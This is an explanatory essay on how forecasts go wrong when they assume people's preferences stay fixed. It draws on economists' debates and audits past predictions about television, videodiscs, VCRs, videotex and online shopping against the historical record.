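# Forecasting errors from assuming that preferences stay fixed when technology changes them

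## What it means to assume that preferences stay fixed

Forecasting the use of a new technology requires estimating what its future users will want. Most of those users do not have the technology yet, so forecasters often ask what people want today, or infer it from how they live, and carry the answer forward. In doing so, they make the fixed-preference assumption, which is that people who have lived with a technology will want what they wanted before they had it. Economists have debated this assumption for decades, mostly for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. Much of the vocabulary for finding the assumption in a forecast and judging how much harm it does comes from their debate.

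Suppose a firm designs a kitchen machine that turns vegetables sour overnight and plans to sell it for 100 dollars. It surveys 1,000 households, and 50 (5 percent) say they would buy one. The firm then picks 200 other households at random, lends each a machine for a year, takes the machines back and offers new ones at 100 dollars. This time 80 households (40 percent) buy one. A forecaster who assumed that preferences stay fixed would have applied the survey figure to a town of 20,000 households and expected 1,000 buyers. If every household in the town had used the machine for a year, 8,000 would have wanted one. The surveyed households may have answered honestly, but their answers reflected what they wanted before they had used the machine.

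### Preferences and the other causes of demand

A preference is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes it as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and distinguishes this state of mind from the act of choosing. Researchers infer preferences from what people say and what they do. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, as in the firm's survey. A revealed preference is what their actual choices show. If someone picks X when Y was also on offer, an observer infers that the person ranks X at least as high as Y. Neither source is fully reliable, because people may shade their answers to protect their privacy or status, and choices depend on beliefs as well as rankings. Nobody has yet had the chance to choose a new technology, so the forecaster has to rely on what people say or on their choices among older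 things.

Demand for a product can rise without any change in how people rank their options. The souring machine could have gained buyers for any of five reasons, and the forecaster would have had to foresee something different in each case.

| Cause | How it could sell more machines | What the forecaster had to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price or better quality | The price drops to 40 dollars, or a new model stops smelling | The path of the technology and its cost |
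| Better information | Households learn that the machine takes two minutes a day | What users will find out |
| Other people's adoption | Neighbours swap cultures and recipes | How many others will buy, and when |
| Changed circumstances | Incomes rise, or more people work at home and cook lunch | Changes that may have nothing to do with the product |
| Changed preferences | People who eat sour food daily come to like it more | What use does to wants |

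The fixed-preference assumption is false only if preferences change. A forecast can also fail because the forecaster overlooked one of the other causes, so a failed forecast alone is poor evidence that anyone's preferences changed. In the invented trial, the price stayed at 100 dollars, which rules out a discount, but the borrowers also learned how the machine worked and what its products tasted like. Some may have discovered that they liked the products, which one spoonful in a shop would have shown them on the first day. Those borrowers learned about a taste they already had, whereas a liking that grows over months of eating is a change in taste.

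In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) defines preferences broadly, as the reasons for behaviour that, together with beliefs and abilities, account for what a person does in a given situation. They include habits, values and addictions. A preference is endogenous if the choices, products or institutions under study helped to form it. To tell such a preference from a response to incentives, Bowles looks at behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If former borrowers order sour dishes in restaurants, or pickle by hand after the machine breaks, their preferences have changed. If they stop as soon as the neighbours lose interest, their preferences probably have not changed.

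### Why economists hold tastes fixed

The assumption is appealing partly because economists who infer a person's preferences from choices need those preferences to stay the same from one choice to the next. Someone who takes tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, at the same prices, is either inconsistent or has changed, and the choices alone cannot show which. Bowles criticizes the assumption as unrealistic but credits it with other merits. It gives economists a common framework for many questions, discourages governments from trying to engineer people's minds, and reflects how little anyone knows about where wants come from.

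*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) made the strongest case for assuming that preferences stay fixed. George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as unchanging and the same for everyone. Their argument was about method. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has stopped explaining, because a change in taste can account for any behaviour. One who rules that answer out has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, including implicit prices. They conceded that nobody could prove the thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by the explanations it yielded.

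Music was their first test. Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* trained generations of economists, had remarked that the more good music a person hears, the stronger the taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's model people do not want records or concert tickets for their own sake. They want things they produce for themselves out of purchases, time and skill, and one of these is music appreciation, $M$. An unchanging utility function ranks amounts of $M$ against amounts of everything else. Appreciation in period $j$ depends on listening time $t_j$ and on musical skill $S_j$, and skill depends on past appreciation and on education $E_j$:

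$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

Nobody sells appreciation, but it has a "shadow price", the cost to the listener of producing one more unit. Suppose a listener values an hour of her time at 20 dollars. As a novice, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, so a unit costs her 20 dollars. Years later, an hour yields four units, so each costs 5 dollars. (In the full model, the novice's price is somewhat lower because her early listening also builds skill.) She now consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, just as she would buy more apples if their price fell, and not because her tastes have changed.

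Whether she also spends more hours listening depends on how strongly she responds to the lower price. Suppose her price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the amount she wants rises when the price falls by 1 percent, is constant at 1.5. If the price falls to a quarter of its original level, her appreciation rises eightfold. Each hour now yields four times as much appreciation, so her listening time doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, her appreciation only doubles and her listening time halves. Listening hours and concert attendance can therefore rise or fall even when tastes stay fixed.

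Heroin works the opposite way. Past use reduces the capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin to produce. A user whose demand for euphoria barely falls in response will take more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it. One prediction Stigler and Becker drew from this is that a tax should reduce the use of goods like music more than the use of goods like heroin. They also argued that a lasting change in the environment alters the habits of the young more than those of the old because older people have more skill invested in the old ways and fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones.

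Gene Callahan, writing for the Mises Institute in 2001, objected that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes of taste by definition, since they called everything people ordinarily mean by a change of taste "consumption capital". The objection is fair wherever nobody measures the skill separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It is less fair to the prediction about taxes, which could turn out to be false. Becker later extended the idea to habit and peer pressure in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), which treats past experience as a stock of personal capital and social influence as a stock of social capital.

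The scheme fits some cases badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of appetites that vary with blood sugar and hormones, and of people outgrowing childhood pleasures, where it would be odd to say that only beliefs had changed. It adds that self-restraint makes little sense unless people can plan to change what they will later want.

### Wants that production creates

The opposing tradition starts from the observation that producers help create the wants they serve. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that as a society grows richer, the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them too. This happens passively when people come to want what their neighbours buy, and actively through advertising. He likened someone who defends production by citing these wants to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel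 for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He concluded that economists could no longer assume that people are better off when production is higher.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed with Galbraith that production creates many wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. Hayek argued that few wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn nearly all the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, for example. If wants were unimportant because production gave rise to them, literature, music and painting would be unimportant too. Hayek also denied that producers control what people want. Each firm tries to shape its customers' wants, but so do its rivals, and the example of other consumers has more influence than any firm. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions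 "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what people want.

Hayek was logically right that a want's origin does not determine its importance, but his reply does not support the fixed-preference assumption. He and Galbraith both held that what people want depends on what others around them make and use, which is enough reason for a forecaster to distrust a survey of people who have never used the product. Dold and Lewis (2022) point out in *F.A. Hayek on the political economy of endogenous preferences* that this dependence also appears throughout Hayek's wider work, even though he told economists to take preferences as given.

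Stigler and Becker answered Galbraith by arguing that an advertisement supplies knowledge about a product, "whether real or fancied". The household then believes that it gets more out of each unit, which amounts to a lower price. A model that treats a false belief as a price cut can predict sales well enough, but a fall in its "price" no longer shows whether the buyer has gained.

Bowles moved the argument from advertising to institutions. Markets, firms and schools determine who meets whom and which tasks people perform, and he held that these experiences form lasting wants. He compared acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people mostly pick up without intending to, and from friends and rivals more than from broadcasts. Studies he cites found that personal contact did more than advertising to make people switch brands of food and soap, which favours Hayek's account of influence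 over Galbraith's. Bowles also reports an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke changed people's attitudes in under four hours by giving them sets of tasks, even on subjects as remote from the tasks as family life. But he wrote that few of the effects he described had support that would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that he knew of no evidence that choices prompted by a market setting persist once the setting is gone.

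### What turns on the dispute

Bowles warned that people who ignore endogenous preferences can "neither accurately predict nor coherently evaluate" the effects of a policy. The dispute matters much more for one of these tasks than for the other.

Suppose demand for the souring machine rises with the number of months a household has already used one. Stigler and Becker would say that use builds skill, and Bowles that it creates a want. The difference matters little for predicting demand for that machine, because either way the forecaster needs an equation in which past use affects present demand, and sales figures will usually fit both explanations. The forecasting error comes from leaving past use out. The difference does matter when a forecast has to carry over to another product, because skill with one machine may be useless with the next, while a liking for sour food would help to sell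 any of them.

Judgments of welfare depend heavily on whether preferences are assumed to stay fixed. Suppose a household would have refused a machine at 100 dollars but, a year later, would not part with it for 300. If the household has only become more skilled at using the machine, a single preference ranking applies throughout, and the household has gained by that ranking. If its wants have changed, there are two rankings. The purchase was a waste by the earlier one and a bargain by the later one, and neither ranking provides a basis for choosing between them. In Stigler and Becker's model of heroin use, a user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. That conclusion depends on the user having the same tastes before and after.

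Some philosophers try to avoid this difficulty by counting only the preferences a person would hold after calm reflection with full information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those preferences are. It is also unclear whether full information about the machine includes the experience of living with it. If it does, the later ranking is by definition the one that counts.

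Economists have begun to raise the same problem about artificial intelligence. The Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, argues that people now form some of their wants in conversation with AI systems, which makes their choices a less reliable guide to their wellbeing. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. This is closer than advertising was to the case Hayek allowed for, though many firms still compete to supply such systems.

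Forecasters can expect people's preferences to change too little or too much. They expect too little change when they assume that people will want the same things after they have a technology as before. For example, a 1966 prediction was that remote shopping would flop because women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. Survey respondents tend to make the same mistake about themselves because of projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future preferences will resemble one's present ones. Forecasters can also expect too much change by assuming that people will come to want whatever a technology makes possible and give up older habits to get it.

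Either mistake can make a forecast too low or too high, because using a technology can weaken a want as well as strengthen it. If the 50 keen households in the survey had bought their machines and tired of sour food by spring, a forecast of lasting use that assumed fixed preferences would have been too high.

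## Checking old forecasts against the record: television and home video

People mostly remember old forecasts about television as jokes about experts who misjudged the public. They usually quote a single sentence without the argument around it, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecaster was wrong about what people wanted or about something else, such as the price of a set. Learning from such a forecast requires checking it first, in five steps.

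1. Find the original text. Read what surrounds the quotation, and note who wrote it, where and when.
2. State what the forecaster predicted, for whom and by what date, in terms that the record could contradict.
3. Write out the premise about people as a full sentence, such as "families will not rearrange their evenings around a screen".
4. Find the outcome in a measure that fits the prediction. Sales of sets cannot settle a claim about hours of viewing.
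5. List the rival explanations for any miss: price, quality, information, other people's adoption, changed circumstances, and whether people could get the product at all.

Even when none of these explains a miss, preferences may not have changed, because the forecaster may have misread the ones people already had. If a family in 1939 would have preferred a good evening of television to an evening of radio the first time they were offered the choice, a forecast that television would fail was already wrong when it was made.

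### What happened to television

Regular television broadcasting began in New York in April 1939, at the opening of the World's Fair. According to press reports transcribed in *April 1939* (2025), receivers cost between about $175 and $800, the largest picture was less than ten inches wide, and signals carried about 50 miles. Perhaps 100 to 200 sets were tuned in on the first day. By the end of 1941 Americans had about 10,000 sets, half of them in New York, according to Leo Bogart's *The Age of Television* (1956), which brought together the period's audience research. The war then stopped sales of new sets.

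The table below combines Bogart's ownership figures with the A. C. Nielsen Company's viewing measurements. The shares for 1946 to 1948 are upper limits, calculated from the number of sets in existence. The 1949 share comes from a different survey than the later ones, so the change from 1949 to 1950 means little. The last row is a round number from Jake Rossen's *Poor Reception*, a collection of failed predictions.

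| Year | Sets made, or homes with television | Share of US homes | Hours a day the set was on, per television home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 6,500 made | under 0.1% | |
| 1947 | 179,000 made | under 0.3% | |
| 1948 | nearly 1 million made | under 3% | |
| 1949 | | 6% (September) | |
| 1950 | 3.1 million homes | 7% | 4.5 |
| 1951 | 10.0 million homes | 23% | 4.7 |
| 1952 | 16.0 million homes | 37% | 4.8 |
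| 1953 | 21.2 million homes | 46% | 4.7 |
| 1954 | 27.7 million homes | 58% | 4.8 |
| 1955 | 32.0 million homes | 67% | 4.9 (estimate) |
| 1956 | 35.1 million homes | 73% | |
| About 1960 | | about 90% | |

Nielsen attached meters to sets, so the last column shows how long a household had its set on, not how long each person watched. The sample was also small, with 466 metered sets representing 13 million in 1951. A 1954 survey of set-owning families in Iowa covered individual viewing. On a weekday, men watched for 3 to 3.6 hours and women for 4.4 to 5.1 hours, depending on whether they lived in a town, in a village or on a farm.

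Many families could not have used a set at any price because they lived out of range of a station. From September 1948 to July 1952 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American stations, stopped issuing permits for new stations while it worked out how to allocate channels. The share of homes within range rose only from 56 percent in 1950 to 62 percent in 1952, then jumped to 95 percent by 1954. Dividing ownership by coverage gives a better idea of demand. Among homes within range, about 13 percent had a set in 1950 and about 60 percent in 1952.

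### The family that had no time

The best-known failed forecast about television is a 1939 remark in the New York Times that people would have to sit with their eyes glued to a screen, and that "the average American family hasn't time for it". People who repeat the remark disagree about where it came from. *TV Predictions* (2012) lists it as an editorial, Elon University describes it as a review of a demonstration at the World's Fair, and Rossen credits an unnamed reporter. None gives a headline or an exact date. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1939), a trade newsletter, shows that Orrin E. Dunlap Jr. was the paper's radio editor in the spring of 1939. His articles are a sensible place to start looking, but his job alone does not prove that he wrote the remark.

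The type of article matters because an editorial would give the newspaper's own view, whereas a reporter might have been passing on what broadcasters thought. Broadcasters certainly had the same worry. A news story of March 1939, transcribed in *March 1939 Part 1* (2025), reported that radio executives were unsure whether the public would change its domestic habits for television, since nobody can watch a programme while wandering around the house. That October, James Brandon wrote in a South Carolina newspaper that television would only supplement radio because it demanded fixed attention. The premise that people would go on using home entertainment as they used radio, in the background of other activities, is therefore well documented, even though the famous sentence is not.

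The remark gives no deadline or quantity. On a fair reading, it predicts that families would give television little time even if they had a set. For years nobody could have shown this to be wrong, because so few people had television. Philco's merchandising manager put sales in the New York area at fewer than 400 sets in the first five months. An auditor in 1945 might have marked the forecast correct, although prices, short range and the war were enough to explain why there were so few sets. The forecast had plainly failed by 1950, when the average television home had its set on for four and a half hours a day.

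Families made much of their time for television by cutting back on other media. Bogart describes a study in Fort Wayne, Indiana, that measured the same people's habits before and after they bought a set. Their total time with newspapers, magazines, radio and television rose from 3 hours 10 minutes a day to 4 hours 27 minutes. They now spent almost as long with television as they previously had with the other three together. Since the total rose by only 77 minutes, as much as about 110 minutes of their daily viewing must have come from time spent with the other media. Bogart suggests that the other 77 minutes came from sleep, rest, "sitting around" and chores that people had once stretched out to fill empty hours. However, he notes that the novelty of television was especially strong for new owners like these.

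Changed circumstances also helped television spread, because families had more time than the ones the 1939 forecasters knew. By 1950, about 70% of homes had an electric washing machine. Self-service shops, where shopping was quicker, accounted for about 30% of grocery spending in 1939 and more than 80% by the mid-1950s.

The premise about attention held up better for daytime viewing. In November 1938, Eldridge Peterson predicted in *Printers' Ink*, an advertising magazine, that housewives would not be readily available for television in the early morning because they would be making breakfast, getting children off to school and shopping. The advertising agency Cunningham and Walsh later ran yearly surveys in New Brunswick, New Jersey, which it called "Videotown". In 1951, only 2 percent of housewives there who had a television set watched on an average weekday morning, and 10 percent watched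 in the afternoon. By 1955, the figures had risen to 17 and 27 percent.

Stations had meanwhile filled out their daytime schedules and improved the programmes. They also broadcast serials that viewers could follow without watching closely. Bogart writes that daytime serials had to move "at a snail's pace" and keep retelling the story because the audience changed from one episode to the next. The repetition also suited viewers who were ironing or kept leaving the room. Still, in January 1955, only 17 percent of American homes had television on in the hour before noon, compared with 67 percent between nine and ten at night. Research on morning radio had already found that most of the women who could have tuned in but didn't were unable to listen while they worked, and Bogart expected this to be a bigger problem for television. Having to look at the screen did limit viewing, but mostly when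 people had work to do.

Whether anyone's preferences changed is less clear. Bogart thought television had brought out changes already under way and had not transformed what Americans valued. The timing of viewing gives him some support. Families watched most in the first weeks after getting a set, then settled at a lower level without returning to their old routines. If they had needed months to acquire a taste for television, their viewing should have started low and climbed. The pattern looks more like a want that forecasters had overlooked, plus some novelty. But a habit could still have formed later and kept people watching after the novelty wore off. Finding out would take an experiment on viewers' wants rather than a count of hours.

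### Forecasts that viewers would get bored

On 25 August 1945, Dyson Carter told readers of the *Sun-Times* of Owen Sound, Ontario, that films in the living room would be interesting "for a while". He wrote that four hours an evening would be too much, and that even one show a night would be. He said tests showed that people would not watch films at home nearly as often, or for as long, as they would listen to the radio.

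The passage, which Rossen reproduces, does not identify the tests. In one trial before the war, about 500 people watched NBC's experimental programmes on 100 receivers in the homes of NBC and RCA executives. A reporter in 1939 called them a "command" audience. No evidence links Carter to this trial, and it would have been weak support for him because NBC used it to decide on a mix of programmes, and the executives' households were unlikely to be representative of the public.

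Carter's claim about watching four hours an evening was right if he meant the average person, because people in Videotown's television homes averaged 2.2 hours on a weekday evening in 1951 and 2.6 in 1955. His claim that one show a night would be too much was wrong, since 85 percent of people in those homes watched on an average weekday evening in 1955. His comparison with radio was also wrong, if it covers television as a whole, because new owners in Fort Wayne gave television almost as much time as they had given to radio, newspapers and magazines together.

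Carter was writing about films, though, and the manufacturer Zenith tested films at home in Chicago in early 1951. Fortune's *TV's time of trouble* (1951) reports that Zenith broadcast scrambled films to 300 families, who could phone an operator and pay a dollar to unscramble one. Most of the films were at least two years old, but the average family bought 1.7 a week, more than three times the national rate of cinema-going. People were clearly willing to watch films at home. But 1.7 films fill perhaps two and a half hours a week, probably much less than most families spent with the radio, so Carter's comparison may well have been correct for old films at a dollar each.

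A more famous version of the boredom forecast is that people would soon tire of staring at a "plywood box" every night. It is usually attributed to Darryl Zanuck, head of the film studio 20th Century-Fox, and dated 1946. David Fisher, who compiled a reference site on media history, lists its source as unknown. David Pogue repeated it in *Scientific American* with only Zanuck's name, studio and year. Rossen gives a newspaper and date for most of his other quotations but not for this one. The wording also varies. In the longer version, television would lose any market it captured after six months. The version in *Quotes*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, omits the six months, which was the forecast's only deadline.

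Repetition by reputable publications doesn't make the line more reliable if none of their writers has seen the original. An auditor can still test the idea that viewers would get bored, but should not use the line as evidence of what film executives believed. Stanton Griffis of Paramount is a better source for that. In March 1939, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that he called television a friend of the cinema and expected people's "gregarious instinct" to keep drawing them to public entertainment.

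The evidence on whether people grew bored with television is ambiguous. In Videotown in 1955, people in homes that had bought a set before 1951 watched for 12.2 hours over the five weekday evenings, compared with 5.7 hours in homes that had bought one in 1954. Use may have strengthened the taste for television, but the early buyers had also been the heaviest radio listeners and might have watched more from the start.

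The national average is stronger evidence, because average viewing rose slightly as less enthusiastic households bought sets, when it should have fallen. Extra channels do not seem to explain the rise, because Bogart reports that about 40 percent of sets were on in the evening whether an area had one channel or five. Better programmes, longer broadcasting hours and a growing attachment to television could each explain it.

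### Fortune's doubts about set ownership

In August 1951 the editors of Fortune wrote that any increase in set ownership large enough to cure the industry's troubles was "more a dogma than a probability". They were forecasting that year's audience, and thought it likely that too few sets would sell, beyond the 13 million in use, to enlarge it materially. They also predicted that television's coverage would approach radio's "within a generation at the outside". The first quotation, read alone, wrongly suggests that they thought the public did not want television.

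Their reasons were mostly about supply and cost. The licensing freeze had left the country with 107 stations. After the Korean War broke out, warnings of shortages had led people to buy early, so by April 1951 manufacturers and shops had two million unsold sets. In June the Supreme Court upheld approval of a colour system developed by the broadcaster CBS, and many buyers decided to wait for it. Ownership in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles had already reached 55 to 60 percent.

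The editors mentioned preferences only when they described the remaining hold-outs. Some were poor, and others were a "resolute band of skeptics who have the cash but not the inclination". The editors thought that much lower prices would win over the poor and that much better programmes would win over the sceptics, so they did not treat the sceptics' refusal as permanent.

The forecast was too low. In cities of 500,000 people or more, the share of homes with television rose from 53 percent in July 1951 to 69 percent a year later, and to 87 percent by 1955. National ownership rose from 27 to 37 percent between July 1951 and July 1952, almost entirely before the freeze ended. These yearly figures don't separate out the last five months of 1951, the period Fortune's editors had in mind, but they make it unlikely that the market was close to saturation. Bogart attributes the growth during the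 freeze to falling prices and improving programmes, which the editors had named as remedies but expected to come later.

In an interview reprinted in *March 1939 Part 2* (2025), William Paley, the president of CBS, said a "vicious circle" made programmes slow to improve. Advertisers would not pay for television until enough people had sets, and people would not buy sets until there were enough good programmes. Once sales picked up, more viewers attracted more advertising, which paid for better programmes, which sold more sets. A forecaster who assumed that programmes would stay the same would have predicted too few sales, even if nobody's preferences changed.

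### Videodiscs and videocassette recorders

With home video, forecasters again had to predict what people would watch at home. In February 1981 RCA launched a videodisc player in the United States at about $500. The company expected to sell 200,000 players and millions of discs that year, according to Television Digest's *Videodisc* (1982), a trade newsletter's week-by-week record. The player could show films bought on disc but could not record broadcasts, so RCA's forecast depended on many households wanting a machine that only played.

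Sales of RCA's videodisc players disappointed dealers within weeks of the launch. By the end of the year some players sold for $299 or less, and early in 1982 RCA cut its player prices sharply, apparently to make its money on discs instead. The rival Laservision system had too few discs, and some were defective. A Japanese system kept missing its launch dates.

The videocassette recorder (VCR) was the larger problem. VCRs already sold for as little as $500 in January 1981, so the disc player had little or no price advantage over a machine that could also record. Films still cost about twice as much on tape as on disc, but tape companies were expected to ease their opposition to rental, and the purchase price would matter little to renters.

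An executive at JVC, the Japanese company that developed the VHS tape format, predicted in the early 1980s that VCRs would reach 70 percent of homes in many countries. Many people dismissed the idea. By the end of the decade, more than 65 percent of American television households had a VCR, and yearly sales had grown from about 2 million in 1981 to more than 12 million.

RCA also made an error in the other direction. It had expected owners to buy about 8 discs a year for each player and had to raise the figure to around 26. Television Digest suggested in an April headline that videodiscs "could be habit-forming", which would mean that using them made owners want more. According to a later headline, "video buffs" dominated the buyers of RCA's type of player. That would explain the purchases without any change in preferences, because the first buyers were already enthusiasts. RCA could have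 separated the two explanations by following the same owners for several years and comparing them with later buyers.

Bruce Klopfenstein (1989), in *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services*, collected forecasts for videodisc players and VCRs from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. He concluded that predicting the adoption of new home technology "remains an inexact science", and that comparing past forecasts with what happened is one way to learn the methods' strengths and weaknesses. He judged the forecasters' assumptions as well as their results, which helps explain RCA's error. RCA was right, and even too cautious, in assuming that owners would buy films to watch at home. Its forecast failed because RCA also assumed that the player would compete well with VCRs and that most households would not care about recording.

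The table below summarizes the audits. It leaves out the "plywood box" line, since nobody has shown that Zanuck made the forecast.

| Forecast | Premise about people | Outcome | Best explanation of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson, 1938 | Housework leaves no time for television in the early morning | 2% of Videotown housewives with a set watched on an average weekday morning in 1951, and 17% in 1955 | Programmes: stations offered more and better ones. The premise was partly right |
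| New York Times remark, 1939 | Families will not make time to sit and watch | Sets were on for 4.5 hours a day in television homes by 1950 | A misreading of existing preferences, helped by better programmes and more free time. Changed preferences are possible but unproven |
| Carter, 1945 | People will tire of films at home and spend more time with radio | 85% of people in Videotown's television homes watched on an average weekday evening in 1955 | A misreading of existing preferences, with better programmes. Price may have limited the viewing of paid films |
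| Fortune, 1951 | Some hold-outs have the money but do not want a set | Ownership in large cities rose from 53% to 69% in a year | Price and programmes, which improved sooner than the editors expected |
| RCA, 1981 | Many households will want a machine that plays films but cannot record | Weak sales and repeated price cuts | Price and features of competing VCRs. Changed preferences are not needed to explain it |

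## Why forecasts of remote shopping failed

The best-known forecast against remote shopping included explicit claims about what people wanted, which forecasters who doubted television rarely made. It comes from TIME's *The Futurists*, a 1966 essay that gathered experts' predictions for the year 2000. Some experts expected a housewife to switch on a video phone, look over the grapefruit at the local supermarket and check the price without leaving her living room. Others granted that remote shopping was "entirely feasible" but were certain it would flop. They argued that women enjoyed going out, wanted to handle the merchandise and liked being free to change their minds.

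The essay attributes this view to unnamed "skeptics" among the futurists. In a 2011 retelling, TIME left them out, wrote that the magazine itself had "pontificated" that remote shopping would never become popular, and added, "We admit, we were wrong." The confusion is understandable, since the essay called it fortunate that such skeptics existed. But the retelling also omits that other futurists, in the same paragraph of the essay, expected remote shopping to work.

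### What the sceptics assumed

The sceptics' argument breaks down into an observation, an inference and a premise that nobody stated:

- **Observation:** Women in 1966 liked going out to shop, handling goods and changing their minds.
- **Inference:** They would still like these things in 2000, and would therefore not buy from home.
- **Unstated premise:** The shoppers of 2000 would be housewives with plenty of free time.

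The premise shows in the essay's other predictions. The essay describes an "A.D. 2000 housewife" whose robots wash the dishes, vacuum the rugs and cut the grass. The futurists expected nearly everything in her home to change, but assumed she would still be a housewife. The essay also quotes an estimate that only 10 percent of the population would be working, compared with 40 percent in 1966. For someone with that much leisure, a trip to the shops would be a pleasant way to fill an afternoon. TIME called "extrapolation from yesterday and today" the basic tool of forecasting, and conceded that social changes are far harder to predict than technological ones.

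Not everyone who accepted that premise made the same forecast. The Public Domain Review's *Too Computerised?* describes *1999 A.D.*, a 1967 film in which the father works a few days a week and the mother, freed from housework, takes up pottery and does her "fingertip shopping" from a command centre in the kitchen. The film-makers made the same mistake about free time as the sceptics, but they predicted remote shopping correctly because they did not assume that a woman with time to go out to the shops would insist on doing so.

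The observation about what most women enjoyed was also incomplete in 1966. Americans were buying remotely by post and telephone, and Sears had sold clothes through its catalogues for generations. About 40 percent of American women had paid work or were looking for it. A forecaster would have learned more about remote shopping by asking why some people used catalogues than by asking what most women enjoyed.

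### Videotex

In the 1980s, a decade before the trials of interactive television, several companies tried selling to people at home through videotex, which sent pages of text and simple pictures over a phone line to a household screen. In June 1981 *Business Week* reported that hundreds of companies were confident videotex would be big business by 1990, according to AJR, a journalism review. The consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton predicted that electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s.

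The newspaper group Knight Ridder and the telephone company AT&T launched one such service, Viewtron, in Miami in October 1983. Customers could use the family television to read the next day's news, look up flights, order meals, shop and bank, but pages loaded slowly. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2003), the terminal cost $600 to $900 and had no other use, the subscription was $12 a month after a free first month, and the phone line cost $1 an hour. A household that bought the cheapest terminal and used the service five hours a week would have paid about $990 in the first year.

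After a year, Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers. By 1985 its owners were selling software that let people connect with a personal computer instead of Viewtron's terminal. When Knight Ridder announced the closure in March 1986, it said that subscriptions had grown from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in six months (Los Angeles Times, *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service*, 1986). The timing suggests that the terminal had kept many people away, although computer owners still paid $13.20 an hour. By March 1986, Knight Ridder had spent more than $50 million, or about $2,500 for each subscriber it had at that point.

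The slow start and late growth in subscriptions are weak evidence about demand for shopping, because people subscribed to a bundle of services. The only evidence that preferences changed with use concerns the banking feature, which many customers tried and then dropped. A forecast based on their initial interest would have been too high.

Times Mirror closed a similar service, Gateway, at about the same time. Industry analysts told the Los Angeles Times that videotex was an idea whose time had not arrived "and may never arrive". They were judging the idea by an expensive product. The Booz Allen forecast was instead too optimistic, since online retail spending did not reach $70 billion until almost 20 years after Viewtron's launch. The consultants were roughly right about how much people would eventually buy online but about a decade too early, mainly because cheap home computers and connections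 arrived later than they expected.

### Delivery, payment and salespeople

Terry Hiller's doubts about electronic shopping, published in *The Futurist* in December 1983, mostly concerned delivery and product display, not what people like. In the passage that Gizmodo's *Electronic Shopping (1983)* reprints, Hiller argued that parcel services could not carry the extra traffic without billions of dollars of investment, which the country could not spare "either now or in the foreseeable future". He also thought a screen was a poor way to display products. A drugstore could display 80 cold remedies in nine square feet, but a television showing each for 10 seconds would need more than 13 minutes.

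Hiller's arithmetic was correct for a screen that shows one product at a time in a fixed order. Once shoppers could search a catalogue and sort the results, that limit on variety disappeared, and online sellers could offer more variety than any shop. He was also right that delivery would cost billions, but he wrongly assumed that all the money had to be spent before there were customers. In practice, carriers and retailers could expand as orders grew.

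Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and long-time network user, made a broader case in "The Internet? Bah!", published in *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995 (The 1995 Blog, 2017). He mocked the promise that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the Internet. In the passage quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, he asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire Internet did in a month. He wrote that there was no trustworthy way to send money online and that, even if there were, the network would lack "a most essential ingredient of capitalism: salespeople".

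Stoll's comparison with the mall reflected only how little anyone could buy online in early 1995, and payment was a technical problem that engineers were already working on. Only his remark about salespeople was a claim about lasting preferences. He explained it in a *Computerworld* interview the same year, also recorded by Elon University, saying that someone buying 5,000 CD-ROM drives or a Toyota Camry expects a salesperson to be there in person, for reasons of trust and commitment.

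### How much shopping moved online

The US Census Bureau has estimated online retail sales since the end of 1999. The table's figures up to early 2026 come from *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a page in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The next figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), and the last from PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

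| Quarter | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|
| Q1 2000 | 0.8% |
| Q1 2005 | 2.3% |
| Q1 2010 | 4.2% |
| Q1 2015 | 6.9% |
| Q1 2020 | 11.9% |
| Q2 2020 | 16.3% |
| Q2 2022 | 14.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 16.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 17.1% |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 18% |

The Census Bureau revised its estimates in the autumn of 2026, so part of the last step may come from the revision. The bureau's definition of an online sale also affects the result. It counts a sale as online if the buyer orders, or agrees the price and terms, over a network, even if payment happens elsewhere. It leaves out travel services and ticket agencies, and so omits the airline tickets that Stoll doubted anyone would order online. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, excludes restaurants, bars, car dealers and fuel sellers because they rarely sell online. By that measure the share was 25.0 percent in the last quarter of 2025,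 compared with an official figure of 18.3 percent before seasonal adjustment.

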